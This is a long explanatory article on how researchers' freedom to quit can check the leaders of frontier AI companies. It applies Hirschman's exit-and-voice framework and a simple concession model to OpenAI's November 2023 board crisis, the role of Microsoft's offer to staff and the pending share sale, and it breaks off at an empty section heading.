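# Employee exit as a check on the governance of frontier AI companies

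## How can the freedom to quit restrain the people who run an AI company?

Frontier AI companies, often called labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies depend on a few thousand researchers and engineers whose skills are scarce and who can usually find work elsewhere. If these employees leave, or threaten to leave, because they object to what their employer is doing, they may be able to change it. The economist Albert Hirschman called this kind of leaving "exit". In the most famous case, in November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the board agreed to his return.

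### Who formally governs a lab

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, and the executives run the business day to day. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic each combine a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, with a separate controlling body that looks after the mission. At OpenAI that body is a nonprofit, and at Anthropic it is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Google DeepMind is a division of Google and has no such body, so the parent company's executives and directors govern it.

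Anthropic's arrangements are the easiest to describe in detail, because the company had to publish them before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust elects a majority of the board. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts that majority at four of seven seats. Shareholders elect the other three, but a single share belonging to the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the shareholder vote, so the public cannot outvote them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that this share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint holding company for 90 days, so the founders would lose their formal control if enough of them left.

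Employees have little role in this chain. Those who own ordinary shares can vote them, but as employees they normally have no say in who sits on the board or what the executives do. Anthropic is a partial exception because it is issuing its staff, apart from the co-founders, a special class of stock. This stock gives them a vote "only on certain limited matters" and no claim on profits.

### Why staff may have power anyway

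Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 essay by a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade, argues that employees can restrain an AI lab because losing them could kill it, whereas losing staff would only inconvenience a company like Airbnb. The argument is mostly about supply and demand. Thousands of people could fill most of the jobs at most technology companies, but an accomplished technologist once told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That number had grown by the time of the essay, but few people could push the frontier any further. The work is closer to science than to ordinary software development and often calls for doctoral training, which takes years, so a lab that loses a research team cannot quickly hire another. Standout researchers were already receiving $5 million a year or more.

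The essay also argues that staff may care more than their bosses about the risks of AI and sacrifice more to reduce them, because they are close to the technology, have less pride at stake in changing their minds, and have less incentive to push up the value of the stock. The author even calls them society's first and last line of defence.

The claim about scarcity is better supported than the claim about motives, because high pay is decent independent evidence of scarcity. For the claim about motives, the author relies largely on private conversations with technologists and executives, and a startup investor has professional reasons to think well of people who leave large companies to found new ones. Another difficulty, which the author acknowledges in passing, is that the line between worker and owner is blurry at a lab. A researcher with a lot of company equity has much the same financial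 interest as the boss.

Even by the essay's own account, staff power has limits. Perhaps no single employee can stop the release of a model. Training one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and the leaders control those budgets. Some people have resigned after finding they could not affect their company's direction, and others replaced them. Scarcity gives staff bargaining power, but they still have to organise to use it.

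### Exit, voice and loyalty

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is about responses to decline in firms, organisations and states. Customers or members who see an organisation getting worse can respond in two main ways. They can exit, which means going elsewhere, or use voice, which means staying and trying to change things by objecting, petitioning or organising. Economists had mostly studied exit and political scientists had mostly studied voice. Hirschman worked out how the two affect each other.

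The freedom to quit can restrain managers partly by making employees' complaints more effective. A manager can safely ignore a complaint from someone who has nowhere else to go, but has more reason to take it seriously if that person could leave. The employee need not mention leaving, as long as both understand that it is possible.

But easy exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality, and who would have complained loudest, are often the first to leave. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which ran badly for years despite competition from lorries. The most demanding shippers moved their goods to the roads, so the railway lost the customers who would have made the most trouble for it. Their departure put too little pressure on management to make up for the loss of their complaints, because public money covered the railway's losses.

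Loyalty, the third term in Hirschman's title, is an attachment that makes people slow to leave even when something better is available. It keeps critics inside long enough to try voice. Too much loyalty weakens voice, because someone who would never leave can't credibly threaten to. Hirschman therefore saw loyalty as most useful when it delays exit without ruling it out.

The same reasoning applies to an AI laboratory. Suppose a researcher objects to a plan to shorten the safety testing of a new model. Managers will take the objection more seriously if they know a rival would hire the researcher right away. But if changing jobs is easy, the researcher may leave without arguing, and the colleagues who stay will be those who minded the plan least.

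Hirschman's idea also suggests that employees can use voice for more than complaint. The Brookings essay proposes that staff press for a seat on the board or for works councils, the formal bodies through which employees in some countries advise management. Either would give staff a permanent channel for voice. They would probably need the threat of exit to obtain it, but once they had it, an employee could object without first preparing to resign.

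### What an employee gives up by leaving

Much of a researcher's pay comes as equity, a share in the ownership of the company or in its profits. Equity usually vests, meaning that the employee earns permanent ownership of it in instalments by staying. Many vesting schedules start with an initial period, commonly a year, when nothing vests. An employee who quits before the end of this period, called the cliff, leaves with none of the grant. One who quits later keeps what has vested and normally loses the rest.

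Even vested equity in a private company is hard to turn into cash, because the shares are not listed on a stock exchange. For many staff, the main chance to sell is a tender offer, in which investors buy employees' shares at a set price. Before its 2025 restructuring, OpenAI granted staff profit participation units (PPUs), which were claims on its future profits, instead of ordinary shares.

### When should leaders give way?

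For exit to work as a check on a lab, five things need to hold:

1. Staff know what the leaders are doing, and know it early enough to object.
2. Staff have a good outside option, meaning the best alternative they would have after leaving, counting pay, work, colleagues and computing power.
3. Their leaving would hurt the company.
4. Enough of them can act together.
5. What they want matches the purpose that the check should serve.

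In a simple model, an employee leaves when the outside option is worth more than staying, where the value of staying includes any equity the employee would forfeit by leaving. In a hypothetical case, staying is worth 12 to an employee if the leaders grant a demand and 8 if they refuse it, and the outside option is worth 10. The employee will then leave after a refusal and stay after a concession, as a useful threat to quit requires.

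If the outside option were worth 7, the employee would stay even after a refusal, so the threat to quit would be a bluff. If it were worth 13, the employee would leave whatever the leaders did, so they would gain nothing by giving in, at least as far as this person is concerned. This example shows both of Hirschman's effects, since better alternatives strengthen the threat up to a point and then make it ineffective. Unvested equity raises the value of staying instead. A new grant that adds 3 to that value, whether or not the leaders concede, would turn the first employee's real threat into a bluff, because staying after a refusal would then be worth 11, compared with 10 for the outside option.

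The leaders have a different sum to do. Let *p* be the chance they give to the staff carrying out the threat, *L* the loss to them if the staff do, and *C* the cost of conceding. Refusing costs them *p* × *L* on average and conceding costs them *C*, so they should concede when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose the leaders would lose 40 (*L*) if the staff quit and 10 (*C*) by conceding, in whatever unit they care about. If they think there is a 20% chance that the staff will carry out the threat, refusing has an expected loss of 8, so they refuse. At 30% the expected loss is 12, so they concede. The tipping point is *C* / *L*, or 0.25. Because *p* is the leaders' belief about the staff, a threat is credible when the leaders expect the staff to carry it out, which means a bluff can succeed and a sincere threat can fail.

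Staff first need to know about a decision. If they haven't heard of it, they can't threaten to quit over it, and *p* is zero. Finding out late also weakens the threat, because reversing course costs more once a company has announced a product and signed up customers than it would have at the planning stage. If *C* has risen from 10 to 30 by the time staff find out, the leaders will reverse course only if *p* exceeds 0.75.

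A better outside option mostly works by raising *p*. If a rival announces that it will hire anyone who leaves, the leaders have more reason to believe a threat to quit. In the example, a rise from 20% to 30% is enough to change their decision. But a researcher whose work needs a very large cluster of chips may not see a well-paid job without one as much of an alternative.

*L* measures how much the departures would hurt. If the company could replace everyone within a few weeks, so that *L* was only 8, even a threat that the leaders regarded as certain would not change their decision, because 8 is less than 10. The scarcity that the Brookings author describes is a reason to think *L* is large, but individual resigners have been replaced, so it may be small for any one person.

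Acting together raises both *L* and *p*. Suppose a company has 100 equally valuable employees and would lose 40 if they all left. One certain departure is then a loss of 0.4, which the leaders will readily accept, and it takes more than 25 to outweigh a concession worth 10. (Real losses are less even, since a few people may matter far more than the rest, and a company may stop functioning long before all 100 have left.) But each employee may hesitate to go first. Collective exit, in which many people leave at once or each promises to leave if enough others do, reduces the risk of going first. It also improves the outside option for anyone who would rather move with their colleagues.

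A serious limitation of the formula is that it has no term for whether staff want what the check is meant to achieve. If *p* × *L* is large enough, leaders will concede to staff who want less safety testing as readily as to staff who want more. The content of the demand affects only *C*, the cost of conceding, which may well favour the wrong demands. Delaying a profitable model is expensive. If *C* is 20 and *L* is 40, leaders hold out until *p* reaches 0.5. Releasing the model sooner may cost them almost nothing, and if *C* is 2, a 5% chance of a walkout is enough to make them concede. Staff will therefore tend to win most easily when they push in the direction that leaders already favour.

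This simple model treats the dispute as a single event, but leaders who concede once may expect more demands, which adds to *C*. Leaders can also change the other terms in advance by telling staff less, paying them to stay or training replacements. If the check works well, it may leave little evidence, because leaders who expect a revolt can drop a plan before anyone objects. A record of open confrontations will therefore miss some of the influence that staff have, and it is hard to say how much.

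### Checking executives and checking the board

"Leaders" has so far meant both the board and the chief executive, whom the board is supposed to supervise. When staff threaten to leave unless the chief executive reverses a decision, they add to the board's restraint on the executive. But if they threaten to leave unless the board reverses a decision about the chief executive, they weaken that restraint, and the chief executive may end up freer than before. The same kind of calculation determines whether the threat succeeds in both cases.

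OpenAI's staff made the second kind of threat, against the board that had dismissed Altman. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Altman was back four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors responsible for the dismissal were on their way out. Staff who overrule a mistaken board may serve the company's purpose better than its directors did, but a board's giving way does not by itself show whether it was mistaken.

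Executives and directors may also put very different values on *L*. An executive with a large shareholding could lose a lot of money if the researchers leave. Anthropic intends its trustees to be "financially disinterested", so they should be concerned with the harm to the mission and not much with a fall in the share price. A director who believes the company does good by staying at the frontier will still fear a mass departure. A director who has come to think the company is dangerous might put *L* near zero, unless the staff would continue the same work somewhere with weaker oversight.

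Anthropic's staff also have formal influence over the overseers. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the trust influences the company mainly by choosing directors, and describes the employees' special stock as carrying votes on "specified protections". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Two of those founders are the company's chief executive and its president, so the staff's vote could help executives defeat the body that chooses most of their supervisors. But if the founders need the employees' votes to do this, the employees can also protect the trust by voting no, without quitting.

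## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and why was the threat to leave believed?

Neither OpenAI's staff nor its investors had such a vote in November 2023. The board of its controlling nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., had the final say over the whole company. When it announced Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) said the board's fundamental duty was to advance the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. Most of the directors were independent, and those directors held no equity in OpenAI.

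Microsoft was the largest investor, having committed about $13 billion, but it had no board seat and no right to one. Much of the evidence about its role in these events comes from OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which went to trial in spring 2026. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the case and found that a 2019 agreement gave Microsoft an effective veto over "Major Decisions" such as a merger or a change in the company's structure. GeekWire does not list dismissing the chief executive among its examples, and the directors did not consult Microsoft before dismissing him. Investors could not vote the directors out either, because the existing directors appointed new ones.

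### The five days

The board had six members. Two were Altman and Greg Brockman, who was OpenAI's president and the board's chairman. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. All four voted to dismiss Altman. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), they relied partly on a report in which Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". In their public announcement on Friday 17 November, they gave the much vaguer reason that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

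At noon Pacific time, the directors told Altman that he was fired and immediately published the announcement. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had learned the night before that she would become interim chief executive. She warned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but announced that he would keep his job. He resigned within hours, though some later accounts say that the board fired him. The same day, SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report of three more departures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman that they would resign.

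On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman to say he had an idea. By that evening Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer, had the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "responsible artificial intelligence"), ready to file as soon as the state registry opened on Monday. Smith wrote that Microsoft could use the subsidiary to support Altman "in whatever way is needed".

Altman went back to OpenAI's headquarters on Sunday to negotiate his return. The directors turned him down and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Late that night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team (Microsoft, 2023). Time-stamped news briefings that appear alongside The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge* (2023) put the Microsoft news at 12:17 am Pacific time on Monday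 and the staff letter at 6:49 am, so the signatories already had somewhere to go when the letter became public.

On Monday most of the staff signed the letter threatening to leave, including Murati and Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Investors looked into suing the board. The directors still held out. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, cites a person with direct knowledge of the negotiations who described the directors as prepared to test whether employees would really quit.

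The directors gave way the next day. By then, Scott had publicly promised OpenAI's staff a role at Microsoft that "matches your compensation" (The Hill, *Microsoft offering to match compensation for OpenAI employees threatening to resign*). Altman spent much of Tuesday texting Microsoft's executives about who might sit on a new board, and that night OpenAI announced his return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him resigned, and D'Angelo stayed. Altman agreed to an investigation into the events that led to his dismissal.

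### What the staff threatened to do

The letter was less of a commitment than the headlines about it suggested. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) printed the text, in which the signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign from OpenAI and join the newly announced Microsoft subsidiary". That wording left everyone free to stay. Two sentences later, however, they wrote, "We will take this step imminently, unless all current board members resign". This is a conditional promise with no date beyond "imminently", and it fits poorly with the earlier sentence.

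The letter's mix of "may" and "will" suited the staff, whether or not the drafters intended it. A nervous employee could sign and rely on "may", while the directors had to take "will" seriously. Signers had not yet resigned and could still back out. The letter also set no deadline, so there was no point at which the directors could see that everyone had stayed and conclude that the staff were bluffing. These features made the letter easy to sign, so on its own it was weak evidence that people would leave.

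The demands were more exact. All the current directors had to resign, and the board had to appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd" (a technology executive and a former congressman), and reinstate Altman and Brockman. The demands concerned who should run OpenAI and did not address what it should build or how carefully. Being specific probably helped the staff, since the directors could see what would end the dispute.

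The signatories also complained about the board's conduct. In passages quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, they wrote that OpenAI's executives had suggested the directors resign and had then worked "around the clock" for an agreement, but that the board had replaced Murati within two days. In Hirschman's terms, the executives tried voice over the weekend, and the staff turned to exit when it failed.

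By signing the letter, Sutskever demanded his own resignation from the board. The staff settled for less than they had asked for. They stayed even though D'Angelo kept his seat and Hurd did not get one, which suggests that Altman's return was the demand most of them cared about.

The letter differed from an ordinary petition in saying that the staff had jobs to go to: "Microsoft has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees". Microsoft had not said this in public. The Financial Times reported that Microsoft had committed on Sunday to taking any staff who chose to join, but Nadella's announcement mentioned only "colleagues", and Jones (2023), in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*, noted on Monday evening that the company had not commented on any plan to hire everyone. Nadella may have told the directors more in private, but the public had only the staff's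 word for it until Scott's post on Tuesday.

### How many people signed

Published signature counts range from about 500 to 747, mainly because people kept signing while reporters were writing. Engadget first reported around 500, citing Wired and the journalist Kara Swisher, who had posted a count of 505 out of 700, then raised the total to more than 700 of about 770 in an update the same Monday afternoon. Wired's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* gave more than 730. The Financial Times, citing people with direct knowledge, put the total at 747 of 770 by the end of the day. On Tuesday, Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) gave a lower figure, "at least 725", presumably from an earlier count.

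Reporters also disagreed about the size of the company. Swisher put it at 700 employees, as did Milmo and Montgomery in *We will all quit unless Altman is reinstated, warn OpenAI staff*, while most others put it at about 770. The early count of 505 is 72% of the smaller figure and 66% of the larger one. The smaller figure must be too low, because 747 people had signed by the final count. The best available figure is therefore 747 of about 770, or 97%, although it rests on anonymous sources.

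The last 200 or so signatures are weaker evidence of willingness to leave than the first 500. Early signatories took some risk, because they could not be sure how many others would join them. Once two-thirds of the company had signed, an employee was more likely to stand out by refusing than by signing.

### Why the directors came to believe it

In the first section's model, leaders should concede when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance of a walkout, *L* is the harm it would do, and *C* is what they would lose by giving way.

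At the time of the dismissal, *p* seems to have been close to zero. Sutskever said in a 2025 deposition that he had not expected the employees to feel strongly about it either way. By Tuesday the directors had much evidence that the employees did feel strongly.

Brockman, Pachocki and a few other researchers resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anything, with no letter to sign and no announced jobs to go to. Their departures are better evidence of resolve than signatures because they had already given something up. But they were senior people with excellent prospects, and it was much less clear whether a mid-level engineer or someone on the finance team would follow them.

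Microsoft's offer made it easier to believe that the rest would leave too. Toner testified that it "changed the calculus for us" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). She said that Microsoft's involvement had "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" to leave en masse and had given Altman much more leverage to demand reinstatement. This is the most direct evidence available, because Toner was one of the people the staff were trying to persuade. Her testimony also implies that the threat already had some credibility.

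Nadella testified that he was "very concerned" that the staff would leave en masse, which would be "very bad for OpenAI and for Microsoft". He also wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or going to Google or Musk's AI company, xAI, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

Both witnesses had reasons to favor their own accounts. Toner lost her board seat, and may prefer to think that Microsoft forced the board to back down than that the board misjudged its own staff. Musk accused Microsoft of helping to engineer a coup, so it suited Nadella, who ran the company, to say that OpenAI employees were already leaving and that Microsoft had only tried to hire them as they left. GeekWire adds that the exhibits are a partial record, which Musk's side selected to support his claims. KQED reported that the court ruled against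 Musk, but his claims were about OpenAI's nonprofit mission, so the ruling does not settle how much Microsoft's offer influenced the board.

Still, the two accounts agree that people close to the events took a mass departure seriously, and Microsoft's behaviour supports them. Smith's papers for a new subsidiary were ready on Saturday evening, a day and a half before anyone published a letter, which suggests that Microsoft did not expect OpenAI's staff to stay.

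Employees who resign typically lose their colleagues, their project and their unvested equity. Under Microsoft's offer, OpenAI's staff could expect to keep the same colleagues and much the same work, with Altman in charge. After Tuesday, they could also expect the same pay. Nobody had to worry much about going first, because everyone who left would be going to the same place.

In the first section's example, the threat to quit was a bluff when the outside option was worth 7 and real when it was worth 10. Microsoft's offer may have moved many employees from the first case to the second. It probably helped that Microsoft promised to match people's pay rather than beat it, because a much better offer could have drawn away most of OpenAI's staff even if the directors had given in.

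The directors also had reason to think that giving in would work. On Monday, the press reported that Altman and Brockman were still willing to come back if the directors left. Nadella said in interviews that he would support Altman at either company, and he later testified that hiring the team himself was "definitely not my preferred thing".

One reason to doubt the threat was that many employees stood to lose a lot of money if they moved to Microsoft. They were in the middle of a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) considered the deal almost certain to fail without Altman. How much they would lose depended on what Microsoft was willing to pay.

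### The $25 billion estimate

Absorbing OpenAI's staff would have cost Microsoft $25 billion, by the usual estimate. GeekWire describes the figure as Microsoft's own calculation, which Nadella later confirmed in a deposition, but in a court exhibit it comes from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) describes a text exchange between Lightcap, Altman and Nadella. Lightcap estimated that buying out the staff's equity would take $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested share. *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI* (Siegler) quotes a report from The Information that places the exchange on the day before Scott's public promise, which makes it Monday 20 November.

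So the estimate probably began with an OpenAI executive, and Nadella accepted it as roughly right. GeekWire describes it as enough to match pay and unvested equity, but Lightcap mentioned Sutskever's vested units, which suggests he was counting equity people had already earned. Either way, it leaves out the cost of chips and anything OpenAI's other investors might have demanded. Siegler thinks such payments would have pushed the total well past $30 billion.

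At the tender offer's valuation of $86 billion, $29 billion is about a third of the company, a plausible share for the staff of a young technology firm to hold. Spread evenly over 770 people, $25 billion would be about $32 million each, but the real distribution was certainly very uneven, since Sutskever's vested share alone was worth $4 billion.

It is hard to say whether Microsoft would have paid this much, which was nearly twice what it had originally committed to OpenAI. Scott promised to match "compensation", but he did not say how Microsoft would value a claim on the future profits of a collapsing company. Microsoft would also owe nothing if the offer made the board give in, so the offer was weaker evidence that it intended to pay. But Microsoft had strong reasons to honour it. Nadella described the partnership at trial as "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", and said in his deposition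 that the worst outcome would have been for the staff to go to competitors. Microsoft would probably have paid in full for a few dozen leading researchers, though perhaps not for all 770 employees. Even so, by Tuesday the directors would have been rash to count on Microsoft backing out.

### What the board stood to lose

*L* was large by any ordinary business standard. A company that loses 97% of its staff has almost nobody left to run its products or train replacements. Customers were already contacting Anthropic and another rival, Cohere, in case OpenAI stopped functioning. Sutskever said he changed sides because he "thought that OpenAI would be destroyed", and at trial he called his vote to bring Altman back "a Hail Mary", meaning a last desperate attempt to save the company.

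But the board's job was to serve the mission, and the directors did not all agree that the mission required the company to survive. Sutskever recalled in his deposition that executives told the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. He said Toner replied that it would be consistent. A director who held this view would put a fairly low value on *L* as long as the staff simply scattered, because fewer people would then be working together at the frontier. Someone worried about the dangers of AI might even welcome that.

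Microsoft's offer meant that staff who left OpenAI would probably stay together, doing the same work under the same chief executive at a company whose responsibility, as Nadella testified, was to its shareholders. The nonprofit would keep its authority over a company with almost no staff. This may well be what Toner had in mind when she said that the offer had changed the calculation about "the best way to pursue the nonprofit mission". If so, the offer raised *L* as well as *p*, even for directors who were willing to see OpenAI fail.

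Invented numbers can illustrate how much this could matter. Conceding was a serious loss for these directors, because it meant giving up their seats and restoring a chief executive they did not trust, so let *C* be 30. Suppose that before the offer they saw a 40% chance of a mass departure and put the harm from a scattered staff at 35. The expected harm from refusing would then be 14, and they should refuse. If the offer raised the chance to 70% and the harm to 60, the expected harm would be 42, and they should concede. If it raised only the chance, the expected harm would be 24.5, which is below 30, and they should still refuse.

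*C* probably fell as well. The staff had demanded that every director leave, but the final terms let D'Angelo stay and provided for an investigation of Altman. The directors may have accepted on Tuesday what they had refused on Sunday partly because the terms were better for them.

### What Microsoft already had

Researchers who leave a lab normally have to leave its code and trained models behind, so a rival that hires them can't legally use those models. But according to a filing by Musk's lawyers, quoted by Heath, a 2023 agreement gave Microsoft rights to all the intellectual property, except AGI, that OpenAI had developed or would develop during the agreement's term. Siegler points out that large technology companies usually buy a licence to a start-up's technology when they hire most of its staff, but Microsoft already had one.

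OpenAI also trained its models on supercomputers that Microsoft had built for it, so a team that moved to Microsoft would be joining the company that owned its machines. In a podcast interview with Swisher, Nadella said of OpenAI that "we are below them, above them, around them". At trial, as Field and Lopatto (2026) report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, he explained that "below" meant computing power, "above" meant products such as Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and "around" meant the programming interface through which customers use the models. He said he had been trying to reassure people that everything would not crumble if OpenAI disappeared.

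The licence and the machines made Microsoft a much better outside option than its money alone would have, because the staff could resume work there in weeks without rebuilding everything from nothing. The directors could therefore no longer count on the staff hesitating to abandon years of work, or at least losing a year or two if they left.

Microsoft's position had weak points, including a lack of idle computing power. According to GeekWire's report from the trial, Nadella testified that the company could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had diverted scarce resources from its own AI teams. A new subsidiary would have needed either more chips or the ones OpenAI was using, and Microsoft had contractual obligations to OpenAI. The board could also have declared that OpenAI had reached AGI, which would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's future models. But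 that claim would have been hard to defend in 2023, and it would have done little to keep the staff from leaving.

### Would the threat have worked without Microsoft?

The staff would have had other places to go. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, offered to match the full pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, and people at Meta, Nvidia and the start-up Inflection advertised openings. Nadella testified that what began as "a bunch of people leaving" turned into talk of founding a new company. With Altman and Brockman in charge, it would surely have attracted investors, and it would have let colleagues stay together. People had already resigned on Friday with no offer in hand, so *p* would not have been zero.

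None of these alternatives suited everyone. Benioff's pay offer was for researchers and employees on American work visas, which left out many of the people who signed the letter. Researchers who joined Salesforce would have worked on its Einstein products, which were far from the frontier. Google had the chips and the money, but no right to use OpenAI's models. A new company would have had the colleagues and probably the money, but no models or supercomputer at first, and getting them might have taken many months. Employees on visas or with families to support could not easily have waited that long.

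The timing of the board's decisions is only limited evidence of why it gave way. The directors held firm through the weekend, when they knew about the early resignations but Microsoft had announced nothing, and gave way two days after its announcement, which fits the view that Microsoft was decisive. But they also held firm all through Monday, when Microsoft's announcement was public and the letter had more than 700 signatures. The investors' talk of a lawsuit, Sutskever's change of side and the softer terms all came within the same 48 hours as Microsoft's offer, so no one can now separate the effects with much confidence.

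The directors looked for an alternative of their own. They discussed merging with Anthropic and making its chief executive, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI, which Toner called "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". A merger would have lowered *L* by giving the board another set of researchers and leaders. The talks were very short, and Sutskever recalled that Anthropic had raised practical obstacles. If the staff had faced months of separate job interviews, the board would have had more time to pursue a merger or to let Shear try to win people over.

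The threat would probably have been much weaker without Microsoft, and quite possibly too weak to work. OpenAI would still have lost Altman, Brockman and a number of its best researchers, which might have been enough to make the directors resume negotiations. But the other employees would have had to decide individually whether to follow, each with a different job offer or none, and the directors could have waited to see how many left before deciding whether to give in.

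## Why did OpenAI's staff sign, and how much did the share sale matter?

When the directors dismissed Altman, OpenAI's employees were weeks away from selling shares at a price that would have made some of them rich, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead without him. Employees may have signed the letter to protect that money, out of loyalty to Altman, for fear that OpenAI would collapse, or under pressure from colleagues. Their motives matter because, if the directors had refused its demands, those who signed out of loyalty would probably have followed Altman to Microsoft, while those who signed under pressure might well have stayed.

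### The unfinished share sale

In October 2023 Thrive Capital, a New York venture capital firm founded by Joshua Kushner, agreed to lead a tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. That was almost three times the valuation at which Thrive had invested early that year, according to *The rise of Joshua Kushner* (Shontell, 2023). The Information reported that the investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, "and conceivably more", from employees and other investors.

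The deal was in its final stages when the directors dismissed Altman, but Thrive had not yet sent any money. The next day, The Information reported that the sale was in jeopardy. Three former employees who had planned to take part expected no sale, or a lower price. By that night the sale looked safe again, but only because staff were working to bring Altman back. On Monday, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investors, Led by Thrive, Angle to Bring Back Altman* reported that Thrive was proceeding on the assumption that he would return. According to NDTV, Thrive had also told OpenAI that Altman's departure would affect Thrive's actions. After he returned, the sale was going ahead again and was due to close in December.

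The staff's payout depended on Altman partly because Thrive, the main buyer, had made it depend on him. If Thrive had promised to buy the shares whoever ran the company, employees would have had less reason to care about the outcome. But Thrive was unlikely to promise that, because it thought the company was worth much less without him.

Dividing $1 billion among 770 employees gives an average of about $1.3 million each. *The New World* (Stern, 2025), a friendly profile of Kushner, puts the offer at $500 million, of which Thrive would supply $400 million. That would halve the average to about $650,000. Stern dates the agreement to August, so the plan may have grown by November.

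Neither average describes a typical employee. Outside investors and former employees could sell too, so current staff would have received less than the total. Many current staff were also new. OpenAI had about 400 employees when it finished an earlier tender offer in 2023, according to The Information's *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*, so at least 370 of the 770 had joined since then. Anyone who had not reached their vesting cliff owned nothing they could sell. Even in the earlier offer, only "some staff" cashed out. Employees apparently had to opt in, judging by a 2023 headline in the writer Gwern's bibliography, "OpenAI Gives Employees Extra Month to Opt Into Plan to Sell Shares". A few early employees probably stood to receive many millions in December, and a few hundred recent ones little or nothing.

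### Money

Lightcap estimated the staff's equity at $25 billion, so the $1 billion in cash on offer was only 4% of what they could lose. They would still have held the rest after the sale, and its value also depended on OpenAI continuing to lead the industry. So even an employee with nothing to sell in December had a financial reason to want Altman back.

Business Insider reported on these reasons in December 2023. Sohail's summary of the report, *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*, puts typical pay at a base salary starting at $300,000, plus $2 million of equity over four years. Equity worth $2 million at OpenAI's early 2023 valuation of $29 billion would have been worth nearly $6 million at $86 billion, if its value had risen in line with the company's. People often discount paper wealth in a private company because they do not know when they can sell or for how much.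 The tender offer gave staff a price and a date, which probably made the loss feel much more real.

One of Business Insider's sources said that Altman was not the best chief executive, but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". A former employee who had kept in touch with the staff called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023). A current employee said nobody wanted to work at Microsoft, which they considered the slowest of the big technology companies. Microsoft had promised only verbally to match people's pay, and one employee doubted it would compensate staff for the equity they would lose.

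This is the most direct evidence for the financial explanation, and there isn't much of it. The sources were anonymous and made up a tiny share of the 747 people who signed. The person who used the word "bluff" no longer worked at OpenAI and spoke after the staff had won, when admitting to a bluff carried no risk. DailyAI adds that the staff were ready to leave, but hoped to join other AI start-ups. If that is right, only the threat to join Microsoft was a bluff, and the directors would have lost the staff even if none of them had gone there.

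Employees had a clear financial reason to sign, but whether they had one to leave depended on what their colleagues did. Suppose an employee's equity is worth 6 if Altman returns. If the directors refuse to bring him back, it is worth 3 if most colleagues stay and nothing if most leave. Microsoft's offer is worth 2, after allowing for the chance that Microsoft won't pay in full. The employee should sign, because signing has no downside and makes Altman's return more likely. If the directors refuse, the employee should stay if most colleagues stay, since 3 is more than 2, and leave if most leave, since 2 is more than nothing. An employee in this position might not have known on Monday whether they would carry out the threat to leave.

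In *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, a discussion among outsiders on the forum LessWrong, one commenter compares the staff's position to a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by defecting whatever the others do, but the employee in the commenter's example is better off leaving only if most colleagues leave too. The outcome therefore depends on what employees expect each other to do, and a letter with 700 names could change those expectations. Even if the letter began as a bluff, it could have become a real threat once enough people had signed.

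### Fear that the company would fall apart

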